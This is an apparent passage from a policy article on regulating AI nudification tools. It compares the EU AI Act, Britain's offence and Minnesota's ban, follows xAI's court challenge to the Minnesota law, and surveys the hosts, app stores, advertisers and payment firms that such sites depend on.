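The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with an annual turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to take the system off the market would hurt it more than the fine.

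The AI Act applies to foreign providers that supply systems in the EU, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The law can cover an anonymous operator abroad, but collecting a fine from one is harder. The Commission would enforce the ban against Grok on X because X is a very large platform, while national authorities would handle most small undressing apps. The ban is only days old, so it is too early to judge how well either will enforce it.

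### Britain's offence and Minnesota's law

Britain chose a criminal offence that depends on a tool's purpose. In January 2026 ministers said that the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act would make it illegal for companies to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. A general editor with a weak filter isn't obviously "designed" for that, so the offence focuses on dedicated apps and leaves chatbot failures mainly to the Online Safety Act. The bill's separate offence for generators of child abuse images covers anything "made or adapted" to create them, including information in electronic form, so it can cover a model file retrained for abuse even if nobody has built an app around it.

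Minnesota's law is broader. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. To nudify a picture of an identifiable person means to show an intimate part that the original did not, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person pictured. The law also bars anyone from advertising such a service.

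| | EU | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Suppliers, and professional users who make such pictures on purpose | Whoever owns or controls the service, and anyone who advertises it |
| What excuses a general-purpose developer | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Only that nudifying a picture with the tool requires the user's technical skill |
| Does consent matter? | Yes | The law has no exception for it |
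| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use |
| Can victims sue under it? | It creates no new claim but leaves national remedies alone | Yes, for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages |
| Foreign suppliers | Covered if they supply the EU | A court can hear a case if either side lives in the state |

"Technical skill" means substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the result. Editing a photo by hand qualifies, but typing a sentence into a chatbot presumably doesn't. It is less clear whether using a downloaded model qualifies, because installing it may take skill even if making the picture afterwards doesn't.

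If Joanne lived in Minnesota, she could sue the operator as soon as she knew which tool the man had used, but she probably wouldn't find out unless police examined his phone. The statute also doesn't specify whether twenty pictures from one upload count as one use or twenty, a difference of $9.5 million in the maximum penalty.

### xAI's challenge to the Minnesota law

Minnesota's bill to ban AI nudification passed by 197 votes to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil-liberties group that often opposes restrictions on speech, supported it (*HF 1606*, 2026). xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and the US Justice Department later filed in support of the company (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

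#### The company's argument

xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" and objects that it also restricts the software people use to make pictures, according to CBS News. Its main complaint is that the ban covers far more than fake nudes. Minnesota borrows its definition of intimate parts from its sexual assault laws, which include the inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so a harmless picture of someone in swimwear could count. TechSpot adds that xAI fears for images of shirtless men.

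The company also objects that the law makes no exception for consent, journalism, art or medicine, and that a developer is liable even if it prohibits such pictures and tries to block them. A business whose users made 100,000 of them could owe $50 billion. xAI argues that Minnesota could instead rely on laws that punish people for spreading fake nudes, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The penalty argument has some force even for a careful company. Suppose a chatbot receives a million abusive requests and stops all but one in 100,000. It would still produce ten pictures, for which the maximum penalty would be $5 million. A court could impose much less, but no amount of effort guarantees that the company will owe nothing. Such a system would probably be allowed under the EU's test.

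#### The state's answer

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office gives the state's fullest reply in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), arguing that the law regulates what a product can do, not what anyone says. xAI describes Grok's pictures as its users' creations, so the state contends that the company has no speech of its own at stake. A court that agreed could apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets a state restrict somewhat more speech than strict scrutiny does.

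Minnesota also argues that the injury happens when the tool makes the picture. Laws against distribution help only after somebody has seen it, and only if the state can identify and reach the culprit. Three women testified to legislators that a man they had known and trusted had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. One said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and targeted more than 80 other women. A database of known images or a removal request could not have helped them before they found out.

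xAI's figures for 2026 list 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC and 244 arrests. xAI treats these figures as evidence of enforcement, while the state cites them as evidence that existing laws haven't stopped the abuse and that the company can recognise it. Both readings are reasonable, because the figures don't include how many abusive requests xAI blocked.

The state is less convincing on swimwear and satire. It says the law doesn't cover a photograph of a swimmer in tight trunks but does cover an image in which Grok has edited a fully clothed man into the same trunks. It suggests that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician can use Photoshop. But it also says the law exempts satire completely because it covers only realistic pictures, in which case the satirist wouldn't need to use Photoshop instead.

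For consensual pictures, the state points out that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. That alternative works for couples but not for a surgeon's preview of an operation, because the result can't be photographed beforehand.

Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, compares the ban with Minnesota's older law on sharing intimate images, which the state's supreme court upheld in *Casillas*. That law required intent and a lack of consent, and had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, science and matters of public interest. The new law has none of these limits. This difference is a serious problem for the state if a court applies strict scrutiny. Legislators could fix much of the problem by adding exceptions for consent and medical use.

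#### The rulings

No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's nudification law is constitutional. On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. He called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026). He also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026).

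On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while it considers the case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts weigh a challenger's chance of success when deciding whether to grant such orders, so the hold is a bad sign for Minnesota, but it doesn't decide whether the law violates free speech.

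The law affected one large supplier during the two months it was in force. xAI had told the court it could switch off the image-editing feature selectively, and Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). An anonymous website may not respond to the threat of large penalties as an identifiable company with assets and lawyers does.

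Arkansas took a narrower approach in 2025. According to Ding and colleagues, its law lets the attorney general sue the provider of an image generator that made a sexual deepfake, but only if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. This condition resembles the EU's test and would avoid xAI's complaint that Minnesota punishes careful developers along with careless ones.

### The companies around a tool

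A nudification website needs other technologies besides an AI model. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into eleven categories and group those categories by what they contribute.

| Contribution | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Making pictures | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps or websites through which people use them |
| Distributing pictures | Social platforms, dedicated sites and private messages |
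| Helping people find tools and pictures | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores |
| Keeping services running | Websites where developers share code and models, and critical providers such as hosting, domain-name and sign-in services |
| Collecting money | Payment processors |

The map identifies companies that can act when the operator won't. It also shows why a restriction can fail, since one model can serve several products. When X limited Grok's public account, for example, Grok's website and app stayed open.

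Many nudification tools share the same few suppliers. In an audit of 85 nudification websites cited by Ding and colleagues, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 sites let users sign in with a Google account. If those three companies refused to serve them, most of the sites would have to rebuild part of their service. They could probably find other suppliers, but these might be slower, more expensive or less reliable.

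#### Suits against operators

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Ten of the sites have since shut down, according to Ding and colleagues, who call the case the first American lawsuit aimed at the tools instead of the pictures. Traffic figures for the 16 sites since the suit do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether their users stopped using such tools or switched to others.

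Figures from different years can't fill that gap because they count different things. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 tools in September 2023. San Francisco's figure of 200 million counts visits, and one person can make many. In a handout to Minnesota legislators, RAINN called Graphika's visitors "users", though some may have looked at a site without using it to undress anyone.

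Suing is harder when the operator is abroad. A teenager in New Jersey is suing the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known undressing apps, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands. A judgment against such a company may be worth little unless the company has money or suppliers within a court's reach. Regulators have sometimes gotten companies to act without a judgment. In November 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner said that a company behind three popular tools had blocked Australian visitors after a formal warning. The sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia.

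#### Advertising and app stores

Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, in June 2025 to stop it from advertising undressing apps called CrushAI on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its ad review. Alexios Mantzarlis, a journalist who later co-founded Indicator, had counted more than 8,000 Crush ads on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year. About 90% of the traffic to Crush's website came from Facebook and Instagram.

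A business that gets nine in ten of its visitors from one company's platforms is very vulnerable to losing access to those platforms. The figure is also awkward for Meta, which had been selling the advertisements. Nobody seems to have published figures for Crush's traffic after the suit. Other advertisers can open new accounts, as Joy Timeline did.

App stores can check software before they offer it, but their checks have missed many nudification tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. Apple removed 28 after the group contacted it, and Google suspended several. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, but these totals overstate the trade in fake nudes because some of the apps also had ordinary uses, such as swapping faces. A store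 that removes only apps advertised for undressing people will miss others that can do it.

#### Search engines and payments

One of the few before-and-after figures comes from Google, which said in July 2024 that changes to its search rankings had reduced people's exposure to explicit images by more than 70% on searches for fake nudes of named people. It published little about how it measured this. In an earlier audit, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 searches about 100 public figures, and almost every search for a name plus "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page.

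Search results for the tools themselves have improved less. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states complained to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo that searches such as "undress apps" still led directly to the tools, with no warning.

The attorneys general also asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of deepfake tools. There is no public count of accounts closed as a result. Pressure from payment companies worked on Civitai, which banned models of real people, but Civitai is a general business that needs card payments to survive. Some undressing sites already accept cryptocurrency. They would still lose impulsive customers if they couldn't take cards, because a teenager who would use a debit card to undress a classmate may not bother to buy cryptocurrency.

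### The end of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 without a court order, the largest closure so far. The site announced that a critical service provider, which it didn't name, had permanently withdrawn and that data loss made it impossible to continue. The closure removed its videos from their main source and broke up a forum where deepfake makers had taught one another and taken commissions.

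Ding and colleagues think service providers could close undressing apps with similar success. That may be too optimistic. MrDeepFakes had a community and years of uploads that its owners could not easily replace. An undressing app needs a model, a web page and a way to take payment. If its host drops it, the operator can copy the model to another host and reopen under a new name the same week.

MrDeepFakes grew out of a deepfakes forum that Reddit banned in February 2018. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to the new site. By the time MrDeepFakes closed, it had about seven times as many users as the forum. The ban didn't necessarily cause this growth, since the technology improved enormously in those years, but it evidently didn't prevent it. Similarly, DeepNude's code spread on GitHub after the app shut down.

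### Are tools the best place to act?

The argument for acting against tools is that a few tools serve many users. Police would have to find each man who makes a fake nude of a colleague, and a platform has to remove each picture, whereas closing one website stops everyone who relied on it, and does so before a picture exists. Takedown and hash matching can't reach the eighteen pictures on the man's phone, but he couldn't have made them if no tool had accepted Joanne's photo.

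Critics answer that he would have used another. They are right that closures alone don't eliminate the supply, as the history of Reddit and DeepNude indicates. But a ban can still prevent abuse if the replacements are harder to find, more expensive or worse than the original. The surge on X happened when Grok removed those obstacles, and the number of images fell when X put a paywall back. Casual users of undressing apps probably respond to such obstacles in the same way. Ding and colleagues want a shared database that tracks all eleven technologies over time, because without one nobody can tell how many users a closure stops and how many switch to another tool.

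Open-weight models weaken the argument more, because operators can build new tools from them and determined users don't need an operator. A ban can't reverse that, but it can keep finished tools out of app stores, advertisements and search results, where casual users would look for them.

The effect on lawful use depends mostly on how a ban is drafted. Banning dedicated undressing apps does almost no harm to lawful users, since an adult who wants a nude picture of herself has other ways to get one. A broader ban, covering any tool capable of undressing someone in a picture, could make developers block medical images, art and swimwear to avoid penalties. The EU's version limits that risk through exceptions for consent and for reasonable safeguards, but it invites disputes over what is reasonable, which a large company can afford to prolong. There is little to dispute about the tool that Joanne's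 acquaintance used, because its purpose is obvious and it has no safeguards. The difficulty there is finding the operator.
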